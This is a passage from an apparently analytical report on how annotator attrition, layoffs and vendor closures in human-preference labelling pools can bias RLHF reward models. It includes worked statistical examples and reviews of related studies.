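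PRISM could still help researchers study a related problem, selective task abandonment in human-feedback data. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations, which would have made 9,000, but the dataset contains 8,011. Some of the missing 11 percent may come from people who gave up partway, although Kirk and colleagues note that some participants had technical difficulties, misunderstood the instructions or lost count. Everyone answered the survey before starting the conversations, so an analyst could test whether the people who did fewer than six held different views from the rest.

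A study of annotator attrition needs a lasting identifier for each annotator, a date for each label and a record of when work was available. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator identifiers among the common gaps in feedback datasets. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent releases of human preference data, but does not consider even these fully open. A buyer's records may not be enough either, because an annotator could leave one contractor, join another and continue to rate the same company's models under a new identifier. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, describes a fragmented market of almost 500 data-work companies that operate between technology firms and workers. According to an estimate in The Nation (2025), Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

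### Layoffs, closures and lockouts

On the evening of 12 September 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the team at 1,500 people before the cut and about 1,000 after. A team that lost 5 percent of its members a month, roughly the rate implied by the Mechanical Turk half-life, and didn't replace them would take about eight months to lose the same share, a third.

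The layoff also changed the kind of people who trained Grok. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, xAI cut its generalists and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts on subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The annotators' work went beyond preference labelling, but a similar change in a pool of preference annotators could shift the labels even if nobody had chosen to leave.

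In August 2025 more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs, most of them at the vendor GlobalLogic. Goreja (2025) describes their work as rating, rewriting and testing answers, which is close to preference labelling. The reason for the layoffs is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some workers heard their project was in a "ramp-down", but others believe the cause was complaints about pay and conditions. A reduction in work might remove people more or less regardless of their opinions, whereas retaliation would remove the most outspoken, who might also be more willing to disagree with a rating guideline. Relations were already tense in February, when a task lead told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions.

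A project can also end while its annotators still want to work. On 11 November 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, shut down a project for Meta called Musen. The project had employed some 5,000 data labelers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor cited "project scope changes" and soon offered contractors places on a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Annotators could then choose whether to accept the 24 percent pay cut, and those with better alternatives were presumably more likely to decline. If a vendor recorded only "project ended" for everyone, its records would not show who left because they declined the lower pay.

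Sometimes a whole vendor shuts down. Sama, an annotation firm that used to work for Meta and OpenAI, told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). In September 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that had supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's early data.

Companies also remove individual annotators. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for this. Before Mechanical Turk closed, at least dozens of its workers suddenly lost access to their accounts, according to a workers' group quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*.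 A buyer would not be able to tell from its own records whether a worker had been locked out or had chosen to leave.

Most publicly reported departures are removals or project closures, but these may not be more common than voluntary exits. Journalists report a layoff of 500 people but have no way of noticing 75 people a month who quietly stop. Still, a single corporate decision can easily remove more people than leave voluntarily over several months.

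### Why annotators might choose to leave

Surveys give some idea of why annotators might quit. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The respondents did various kinds of data work, not just preference labelling. They earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 percent spent more than eight, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. Someone with median pay and hours who also spent eight unpaid hours waiting would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

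Only 23 percent of respondents had health insurance through their employer, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. These are plausible reasons for leaving, but the respondents were data workers in general, not people explaining why they had quit. Because a union backed the survey, it may also have attracted dissatisfied workers.

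Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Loyalty*, asked 300 workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka about studies that required them to return several times. Most wanted to continue with such studies, but the long commitment and low rewards limited their availability. In earlier studies they review, retention ranged from 80 percent after a week to 56 percent over a year. These figures come from different studies, but they are hard to reconcile with a constant dropout rate, since losing a fifth of the remaining workers every week would leave practically nobody after a year. Many workers probably leave early, and those who remain are much more likely to stay.

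Soprano and colleagues report that in the pay experiment by Auer and colleagues, pay affected whether workers abandoned a single task but not whether they returned for the second wave of the study. If annotators respond similarly, higher pay might get more batches finished without keeping more people for the next month.

Some reasons for leaving have little to do with the work. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms found many were highly educated but somewhat removed from the ordinary labour market, for instance because they were migrants or cared for relatives. Such workers might leave when they get a work permit or a nursery place.

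### Failed checks and lost contests

A failed quality check is an obvious substitute for a lost contest, but an annotator who fails several checks may lose access to the work, whereas someone who loses a contest can enter the next one. An analyst who doesn't distinguish quitting from being removed could therefore find that failed checks predict leaving extremely well, simply because the vendor's rules force people out.

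Checks on preference labels are also noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing annotators with experts works poorly because annotators can legitimately hold different preferences. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. If a vendor counted every disagreement with a researcher as a failed check, and disagreements were independent, a typical worker would have about an even chance of failing at least three checks in a row over 20 checks. These streaks would mostly reflect chance and differences in taste. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement, so its workers had no such failures to react to.

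Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators' consistency with their own answers instead. Their model assumes that an annotator judges some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Suppose a vendor shows someone the same comparison twice, and the person gives the same answer whenever they are careful both times. If they are careful with probability η each time, they repeat their answer with probability

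η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2

If an annotator judges the same pair of responses twice, each time following their own taste with probability η and otherwise picking at random, the two answers match 90.5 percent of the time for η = 0.9 and 62.5 percent for η = 0.5. This assumes that the person's tastes are stable and that they don't remember their first answer. A fall in self-consistency might therefore show that someone is losing interest, whatever their opinions are. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a fall predicts that an annotator will leave.

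A missed bonus may be the closest equivalent of a lost contest. Liu and colleagues study contracts that pay one of two amounts depending on an annotator's measured quality. An annotator who narrowly misses the threshold for the higher amount has done the work, gets less money and can try again. A vendor that pays such bonuses could test whether several misses in a row make annotators more likely to leave. It would have to compare annotators of similar quality, because those who often miss probably differ in other ways.

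### Gaps between jobs

In a paid pool, the gap between an annotator's tasks depends partly on the vendor. According to Lambert, vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers of mathematical or coding data have to book weeks in advance. An annotator who labels every day during a six-week contract might then wait three weeks for the next one. A rule that treats a gap three times a person's usual one as a sign of exit would flag this annotator after three days.

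The gap is more informative if the analyst counts only days on which the vendor offered work. Suppose two annotators have both been inactive for ten days, but the first had tasks available on only two of those days and the second had them every day. The adjusted gap is two days for the first annotator and ten for the second. If tasks appear in a shared queue, the vendor would also need to record when people log in and find it empty. A worker who spends eight hours a week waiting for tasks is trying to work, but a log of completed labels would show only inactivity.

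The shortage of work may itself make people leave, as Lo et al. suggested in their study of donation volunteers. Annotators may have a further reason to leave, because unpaid waiting lowers their earnings. A model should therefore include both the adjusted gap and the recent supply of work.

### Session length

Recent session length is the easiest of these predictors to transfer because it requires only a log of when each person submitted each label. It was the most informative feature in the Galaxy Zoo model, although that model predicted when sessions would end rather than when people would leave the project.

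The definitions would also have to change. On Galaxy Zoo, a horizon of 20 tasks meant about three minutes. PRISM participants averaged about 5.3 conversations in 70 minutes, including a survey, so a conversation took at most 13 minutes on average. At that rate, 20 conversations could take more than four hours, and a break of more than 5 minutes between submissions might only mean careful reading.

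Volunteers choose when to stop, but a paid session may end because of a shift, a weekly limit or an empty queue. If a vendor halves the available work, everyone's sessions may get shorter, and a model trained in busier months could wrongly predict a wave of exits. Comparing each annotator with others on the same project in the same week would remove much of this effect. An annotator whose sessions shrink while everyone else's stay the same is a better candidate for a retention offer.

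### Departures that activity cannot predict

None of these predictors can show that a layoff is coming. When xAI laid off annotators, it notified them in the evening and cut off their access immediately, although it reportedly promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November. Until then, an annotator about to lose their job could have had long sessions, short gaps and excellent results.

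Including such departures can also spoil a model of exit. Suppose 75 of xAI's 1,500 annotators had quit in the month when it laid off 500. If an analyst labelled all 575 as leavers, 87 percent of the leavers would be people who were laid off. The model would mainly learn to recognise generalists, and its predictions would be useless for deciding whom to offer a bonus. The analyst should treat layoffs as a competing event and record their date and stated reason.

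Predicting layoffs and closures would require different data, such as contract end dates, the buyer's budget and its demand for particular skills. It would also require data from many projects. Thousands of people lost their place on Musen through one decision, so Musen provides only one observation of when clients cancel projects.

### Forty people and 150 predictors

Even with ideal records, many pools are too small for the models used in volunteer projects. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten events per predictor. If 20 people leave a pool of 40, a model of exit can support about two predictors. Mao and colleagues had roughly 470 positive training points for each of their nearly 150 features. Those points were not independent, because each volunteer contributed many of them, but the difference in scale is still very large.

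Splitting the record into weeks does not increase the number of exits. Forty people observed for half a year could yield up to 1,040 person-weeks, but still only 20 exits. If an analyst tested 150 irrelevant features separately at the 5 percent level, on average seven or eight would appear significant.

The table assumes that 5 percent of annotators leave each month and that the vendor replaces them. The three pool sizes match OpenAI's 2022 pool, xAI's team before the layoffs and Musen at its peak.

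| Pool size | Exits per month | Predictors supported after a year | Time needed to support 150 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 62 years |
| 1,500 | 75 | 90 | 20 months |
| 5,000 | 250 | 300 | 6 months |

The rule of thumb is rough, and flexible methods such as boosted trees may need many more events than it suggests. Even two predictors would be hard to estimate well from 20 exits. If the pool were split into two equal groups and one had twice the hazard of the other, 20 exits would give only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level. An 80 percent chance would take about 65 exits. Twenty exits would also make it hard to test a model. An AUC of 0.75 on 20 leavers and 20 stayers would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.90, so the model could be mediocre or very good.

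A large vendor could combine records from many projects if it let the baseline hazard differ by project. It would also need to follow annotators across contracts, because a typical six-week contract ends long before most of them would have quit.

For a small pool, talking to the annotators is probably more useful than training a model to predict who will leave. Anthropic's researchers kept in touch with their select workers through a Slack channel and email. The workers pointed out that one type of language model took longer to respond, which matters to people paid per task, and the researchers raised the pay accordingly. About 20 workers supplied most of the data, and a model trained on past exits could have detected the problem only after some of them had left.

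## How the loss of annotators can change a reward model

Attrition matters to a reward model when it changes the average preference of the people who label the data. Statistical theory describes when this happens, and a calculation with assumed numbers can show roughly how large the effect might be.

### Three kinds of loss

When annotators leave, the missing data are the labels they would have given had they stayed. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data.

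Annotator loss does the least harm when it is unrelated to preferences. If a software fault locks out a random third of the annotators, the rest have the same mix of preferences as before, apart from chance differences. This is usually called "missing completely at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper does not use that phrase and instead describes data as "observed at random".

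Loss may also depend on traits that the buyer has recorded, but not on preferences among people who share those traits. For example, annotators in one country might leave faster than those in another, while leavers and stayers within each country have the same preferences. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the loss follows a pattern. Analysts can ignore the loss once they adjust for country, for instance by weighting.

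In the worst case, called non-ignorable loss, whether annotators leave depends on preferences that aren't in the records. For example, among annotators of the same country, age and experience, those who like short answers might leave sooner.

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) gives real examples of the last two cases. Women were more likely than men to answer a US survey on adult education, and weighting by sex corrected the imbalance. Surveys also overstate how many Americans do volunteer work, because volunteers are more willing to answer surveys. This difference in willingness persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments cannot remove the bias.

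Seaman and colleagues warn that people may misread "ignorability" as general permission to forget that data are missing. Under Rubin's conditions, an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing, but not the traits that explain it. Ordinary reward-model training leaves those traits out, so annotator loss that a statistician would call ignorable can still bias the scores.

Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians use "missing at random" in two senses. The narrow sense concerns only the data that actually went missing, while the broad sense covers every pattern of loss that could have occurred. Suppose annotators who dislike long answers are more likely to quit, but by luck nobody quits in March. March's labels meet the narrow definition, because nothing is missing, but not the broad one. A manager planning for April needs the broad definition, because those annotators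 are still more likely to quit.

A labelling pool has an advantage over a one-off survey because people who leave have usually supplied some labels first. The National Research Council notes that in surveys with repeated rounds, researchers can use the first round to compare those who later drop out with those who continue. Similarly, a buyer who knows who supplied each label can adjust for annotators' past choices, which may make the loss ignorable, though this does not help with people who left after an afternoon.

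### Different tastes and different rates of leaving

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference for an answer as the average of each annotator's probability of choosing it. The share of labels in favour of that answer is an unbiased estimate of this average if each label comes from an annotator drawn independently from the population. Attrition can break this condition because annotators who have left can no longer be sampled.

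To see what happens instead, divide the pool into groups. Group g starts with n(g) members, of whom a share S(g,t) are still active at time t. Each active member supplies k(g) labels a day and prefers answer a with probability p(g). The group then supplies n(g) × S(g,t) × k(g) labels a day. Dividing this by the total for all groups gives the group's weight w(g,t), and the pooled preference is

P(t) = Σ w(g,t) × p(g)

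With two groups the weights add up to 1, so the change since the start simplifies to

P(t) − P(0) = [w(1,t) − w(1,0)] × [p(1) − p(2)]

Attrition shifts the average only if the groups differ in both their preferences and their rates of leaving. If both groups have the same preference, changing their weights has no effect, and if they leave at the same rate and keep working at the same pace, the weights stay the same.

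Suppose a is a detailed answer and b is a short one. A pool starts with two groups of 500 annotators. The first group prefers a to b with probability 0.60 and has a half-life of 400 days, about the figure estimated for Mechanical Turk. The second prefers a with probability 0.35 and has a half-life of 200 days. All active annotators work at the same constant pace, and nobody replaces those who leave. After 365 days, 53 percent of the first group (2^(−365/400)) and 28 percent of the second (2^(−365/200)) remain.

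| | Day 0 | Day 365 | All labels from the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in first group | 500 | 266 | – |
| Active in second group | 500 | 141 | – |
| First group's share of labels | 50% | 65% | 57% |
| Pooled preference for a | 47.5% | 51.3% | 49.2% |
| Reward of a minus reward of b | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The pool shifts from preferring the short answer to preferring the detailed one, although no individual annotator's preference changes. New labels start to favour the detailed answer on about day 234, when the first group makes up three fifths of the pool. The year's full dataset still favours the short answer because so many of its labels were collected before that date, and it would not favour the detailed one until about day 634. A developer who trained on the whole year's data would therefore get the opposite ranking from one who trained on the latest batch.

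The last row comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a preference P into a reward difference of log(P/(1 − P)). The shift over the year is 0.15, which is small next to the difference of 1 that corresponds to a 73 percent preference. It reverses the order only because the pool was almost evenly split, and attrition of this size mostly matters for comparisons that close. If the two groups had preferred a with probabilities 0.80 and 0.55, the pooled figure would have risen from 67.5 to 71.3 percent and a would have been ahead throughout.

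Collecting more labels from the same people does not remove the 3.8-point shift, even though 10,000 labels bring the standard error down to half a percentage point.

The amount of attrition is also a poor guide to the bias. If both groups had a half-life of 100 days, only 80 of the 1,000 annotators would be left after a year, yet the pool would still prefer a 47.5 percent of the time. In *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998) studied a US income survey that began in 1968 and had lost about half of its original members by 1989. They found no strong evidence that the loss had made the sample seriously less representative of the population. People with unstable earnings and marriages were more likely to drop out, but these traits explained very little of the attrition.

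Whether a shift counts as bias depends on who the model is meant to serve. If 70 percent of its users shared the first group's tastes, the target would be 52.5 percent, and a year of attrition would have moved the pool closer to it.

The pool's departure rate can also mislead. In the example, 7.5 percent of annotators leave in the first 30 days, but only 6.7 percent of those still active after a year leave in the next 30. Each group's hazard is constant, and the overall rate falls because the group that leaves faster has shrunk. A manager might mistake this decline for growing loyalty. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe it as a general effect of the highest-risk individuals leaving first.

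### How recruitment cancels or deepens the shift

Most vendors replace annotators who leave, and the effect on the reward model depends on whom they hire. The table continues the example, but now the vendor immediately replaces each annotator who leaves, so the pool stays at 1,000 people.

| Source of recruits | Preference for a after a year | Eventual preference for a |
|---|---|---|
| Same group as the person who left | 47.5% | 47.5% |
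| Half from each group | 50.1% | 51.7% |
| Same mix as the current pool | 51.3% | 60% |
| First group only | 56.5% | 60% |

Hiring equally from both groups slows the shift but does not stop it. Members of the first group stay twice as long, so two thirds of the people who leave an evenly mixed pool belong to the second group. To keep the pool even, two thirds of recruits would also have to come from the second group. With equal hiring, the pool settles where the first group is twice as large as the second.

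If recruits resemble the current pool, preferences change as if the vendor had hired nobody. Recruits could resemble the pool if the vendor asks remaining annotators to recommend friends, or selects candidates by how well they agree with recent labels. Headcount is 1,000 in every row of the table, so it cannot be used to tell which case applies.

### When a few people supply most of the labels

The formula weights annotators by how many labels they supply, so a pool can change a great deal when one person leaves. Anthropic's most prolific early workers each supplied about 4 percent of its data on average. Suppose one of them prefers detailed answers 90 percent of the time and the rest of the pool is evenly split. The pooled preference for detailed answers is then 51.6 percent, and it falls to 50 percent when that person leaves. In a pool of 1,000 people who contribute equally, the same departure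 would move the average by only 0.04 percentage points.

Even when annotators leave for reasons unrelated to their preferences, the average preference of such a small group can shift by chance. Suppose annotators' individual preferences for detailed answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If 5 of 20 equal contributors leave at random, the average typically moves up or down by about 2.6 points, compared with 0.4 points if 250 of 1,000 leave.

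A large number of labels from one person also carries less information about the wider population than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, for annotators who share working conditions. It can equally be applied to labels that share an annotator. For n labels from one source, the effective number of independent labels is

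n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike labels from the same source are than labels from different sources. With ρ at 0.1, an assumed value, 6,500 labels from one annotator tell a developer about as much about the population's average taste as 10 labels from 10 different people.

The concentration of judgments among a few annotators does not always matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its measures twice, first weighting every pair of answers equally and then weighting every annotator equally to keep prolific ones from dominating. The results differed by less than one point in each category. But the comparison covered only 44 cases, and prolific annotators change the result only if their judgments differ from those of other annotators.

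### One score for people who disagree

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most labels favour, but with three or more the result can be less intuitive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when labels depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

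A Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. At the best fit, the model's predicted win probabilities for each answer have the same sum as that answer's observed win rates. (A penalty on large scores alters this sum slightly but not the ranking.) Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win probabilities, so an answer that wins more often on average must get a higher score.

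The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of answers and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. When the hidden context is the annotator, the model's ranking matches the whole population's Borda count only if every annotator is equally likely to supply a label. Selective attrition violates this condition, so the model ranks answers by the Borda count of the people who did the labelling, weighted by how many labels each person supplied.

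An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for another purpose shows how sensitive this ranking can be. In it, 100 annotators rank three answers from best to worst. Sixty rank them a, b, c; 30 rank them b, c, a; and 10 rank them c, b, a. Now suppose that six of the 30 who rank b first leave.

| | Average win rate, 100 annotators | Average win rate, 94 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 60.0% | 63.8% |
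| Answer b | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| Answer c | 25.0% | 23.4% |

The reward model ranks b first before the six annotators leave and a first afterwards. Both before and after, most annotators prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c. A manager who checked only whether the majority had changed on any pair of answers would therefore miss the change in the top-ranked answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone cannot determine which answer is best on average when people differ in how much they care. Suppose half of users gain 3 units of benefit from b instead of a, and the other half lose 1. On average, b is better by 1. If the first half gained 1 and the second half lost 3, b would be worse by 1. The labels are split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the labels could distinguish the two cases.

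Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students lose far more than the others gain. The same could happen in a pool that began with a fair mix of students if low-income students stopped giving feedback sooner, and the remaining labels would not show how much those students had lost.

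Recent work has looked for extra data that would solve this problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many times the same person must repeat a comparison. Neither kind of data can recover the views of annotators who have left and can no longer supply it.

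Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained one model on labels for helpfulness, one on labels for harmlessness, and one on both combined, with no record of which standard each label followed. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores in the separate datasets, but only 53 percent in the combined one. The method had detected the hidden disagreement, but it can detect only disagreement that is still in the data. If one side leaves the pool, later labels will look more consistent, and the model will appear more certain.

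### New people or changed minds

Labels can also shift when the annotators stay the same. If the pooled preference for detailed answers rises from 47.5 to 51.3 percent, attrition may have changed the mix of annotators, or every annotator's preference may have risen by 3.8 points. The reward model learns the same thing in either case, but the remedies differ because recruiting different people would not reverse a general change in taste.

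The choices of annotators who worked throughout the year can show whether the mix of annotators changed or their tastes did. If only the mix changed, these annotators prefer a at the same rate, 51.3 percent, at the start and the end. If only tastes changed, and at the same rate for everyone, their preference for a rises from 47.5 to 51.3 percent. Both changes can happen at once, as they apparently did among the annotators who checked the *WarBias* benchmark, where the stricter ones left and the rest became more lenient.

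The answers under comparison also change as developers update their model, and this alone can reverse a ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups of users disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising a third answer's share of the comparison data from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data and the same people.

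Changes in individual comparisons may also cancel out when many comparisons are averaged. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared labels from crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs of answers. The two pools disagreed substantially and sometimes picked opposite winners, but both produced the same ranking of the six models that had written the answers.

### Strain as a cause of both altered labels and exit

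Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on how individual annotators change. They propose that sustained stress alters what annotators reward. A stressed annotator might favour answers that comfort immediately, validate feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice. The stress could come from screening violent or abusive material, if the same people also do that work, or from preference labelling itself, when the prompts concern self-harm or abuse.

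This is a hypothesis. The evidence for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that such strain has affected preference annotators or any particular model.

In their simple model, strain affects a fraction f of labels and raises the probability of choosing a comforting answer by δ, so the pooled preference rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 percent, which raises the reward difference by 0.12. Further training can magnify this. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, and with a penalty of strength λ, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. With the same λ, the shift of 0.153 from attrition in the two-group example would multiply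 the odds by 4.6. Real training may not reach this optimum.

Strain that many annotators share is also hard to catch with ordinary quality checks, because annotators who all drift in the same direction still agree with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing material, which only someone with a vendor's records could test. The other four concern the finished models:

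- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should offer more validation relative to practical advice.
- When a prompt falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models should engage supportively more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

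The planned pilot would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It would test whether the proposed measures of style are reliable, but it could not show that strain caused any differences. It would also reveal little about human annotators, because an AI model, GPT-4o, gave the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu.

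Strain could also make people quit, which would complicate the most direct test. Suppose strain affects 200 of 1,000 annotators, and half of those 200 leave and no one else does. The affected share falls from 20 to 11 percent, and the shift in new labels falls from 3 points to 1.7. The problem would seem to be fading because affected annotators had left, but the labels they gave under strain would still be in the dataset.

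Attrition could also produce the predicted pattern without any strain. Suppose half the annotators choose the comforting answer 70 percent of the time and the other half choose it 50 percent of the time. If half of the second group quits within six months and nobody else does, the average rises from 60 to 63 percent. Annotators with long exposure would then appear to favor comforting answers more than newcomers do, although no individual had changed. A fair test would have to follow the same people over time.

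Medical researchers face a similar problem when declining health affects both a patient's test results and their chance of dropping out. *Association between surgery with anesthesia and cognitive decline in older adults* uses a shared-parameter model, which estimates results and dropout together, linking them through a common unobserved factor. For annotators, that factor could be strain, which may affect both how they label and whether they leave.

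The timing of labels also matters when comparing annotators who leave with those who stay. An annotator who normally chooses the comforting answer half the time might do so 65 percent of the time during a stressful last month, then quit. Comparing the two groups' final labels would make this annotator's ordinary tastes look unusual because of the stress. Comparing labels from both groups' first weeks of work would be less likely to produce this error.

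## Tests of reward models trained on different annotators

Researchers have tested reward models on new annotators, filtered or resampled the annotators, swapped one demographic group for another, or estimated each person's bias. These tests give some idea of how much a change of annotators could affect a reward model. In almost all of them, though, the researchers chose whose labels to leave out, whereas in a real pool that depends on who leaves. Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on a full pool's labels and then retrained it after removing annotators in the order they actually left.

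### Accuracy on new annotators

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers divided their roughly 40 contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by contractors in the left-out group. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the left-out contractors.

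The researchers also hired contractors who supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. Like the original contractors, they strongly preferred the trained models' answers to those of the older GPT-3. This is reassuring about replacement hires, but the gap between the models was so wide that people with quite different tastes could agree on it. The original contractors preferred the largest trained model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time.

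The five-group test resembles losing a fifth of the annotators for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Selective attrition probably has a larger effect than the test shows, because OpenAI chose its contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and nothing suggests that any left-out group had distinctive preferences.

A small drop in average accuracy can also come from many comparisons on which the two groups' majorities prefer opposite answers. Suppose two groups agree on most comparisons, but on some, 60 percent of one group prefers answer A and 60 percent of the other prefers answer B. A model trained on the first group picks A every time on these comparisons, which matches 60 percent of the first group's choices and 40 percent of the second's. Each 1 percent of comparisons that split this way lowers average accuracy on the second group by only 0.2 points. The table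 shows how many such comparisons it would take to produce the whole 2.8-point drop.

| Split within each group | Share of comparisons on which the groups' majorities are opposed |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 28% |
| 60 to 40 | 14% |
| 70 to 30 | 7% |

These are illustrations, and some of the drop may have other causes. But the OpenAI result is consistent with the groups having opposite majority preferences on a seventh of all comparisons.

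Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a reward model on a more varied pool, using PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people. The model learned from 1,113 participants and predicted the preferences of 278 others with 64.0 percent accuracy. Raj doesn't report the model's accuracy for the participants it learned from, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy it lost on new people.

Raj's main experiment shows that some changes don't affect accuracy. For each participant, Raj fitted a straight line that converts the model's score into that person's rating on a 100-point scale. This cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, but accuracy on pairs of answers stayed at 68.3 percent, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how generous each person was, which cancels out when the same person compares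 two answers. The rest came from adjusting for how far apart each person rated good and bad answers. That distance can matter for preference labels, because developers use the size of the score differences, not just which answer scores higher, to train the final model.

### Contested comparisons

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded cases where people had only slight preferences. In samples they read closely, answer length contributed to 38 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while factual or other errors contributed to only 14 and 24 percent.

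Reward models scored the two answers in a pair nearly as far apart when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings after the researchers had combined each pair's ratings into a single verdict. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. A developer who looked only at the scores could hardly tell which comparisons might reverse if a few annotators left.

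Majority voting makes such reversals more abrupt. Suppose support for an answer falls from 55 to 45 percent because the pool has changed. In a reward model trained on every label, the answer's advantage would fall from 0.2 to −0.2, and both values are close to a tie. If the buyer collects many votes on each comparison and keeps only the winner, nearly every label flips, and the model learns the opposite preference with high confidence.

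Zhang and colleagues' results show where attrition could damage the reward model, but not whether annotators who leave tend to disagree with those who stay, because the study did not change who did the labelling.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators. They first looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

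In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. This figure is hard to interpret because four of the seven pairs of similar prompts differed in meaning. For example, a careful annotator could reasonably rate a graphic description of cruelty to a cat as much more harmful than a mild one.

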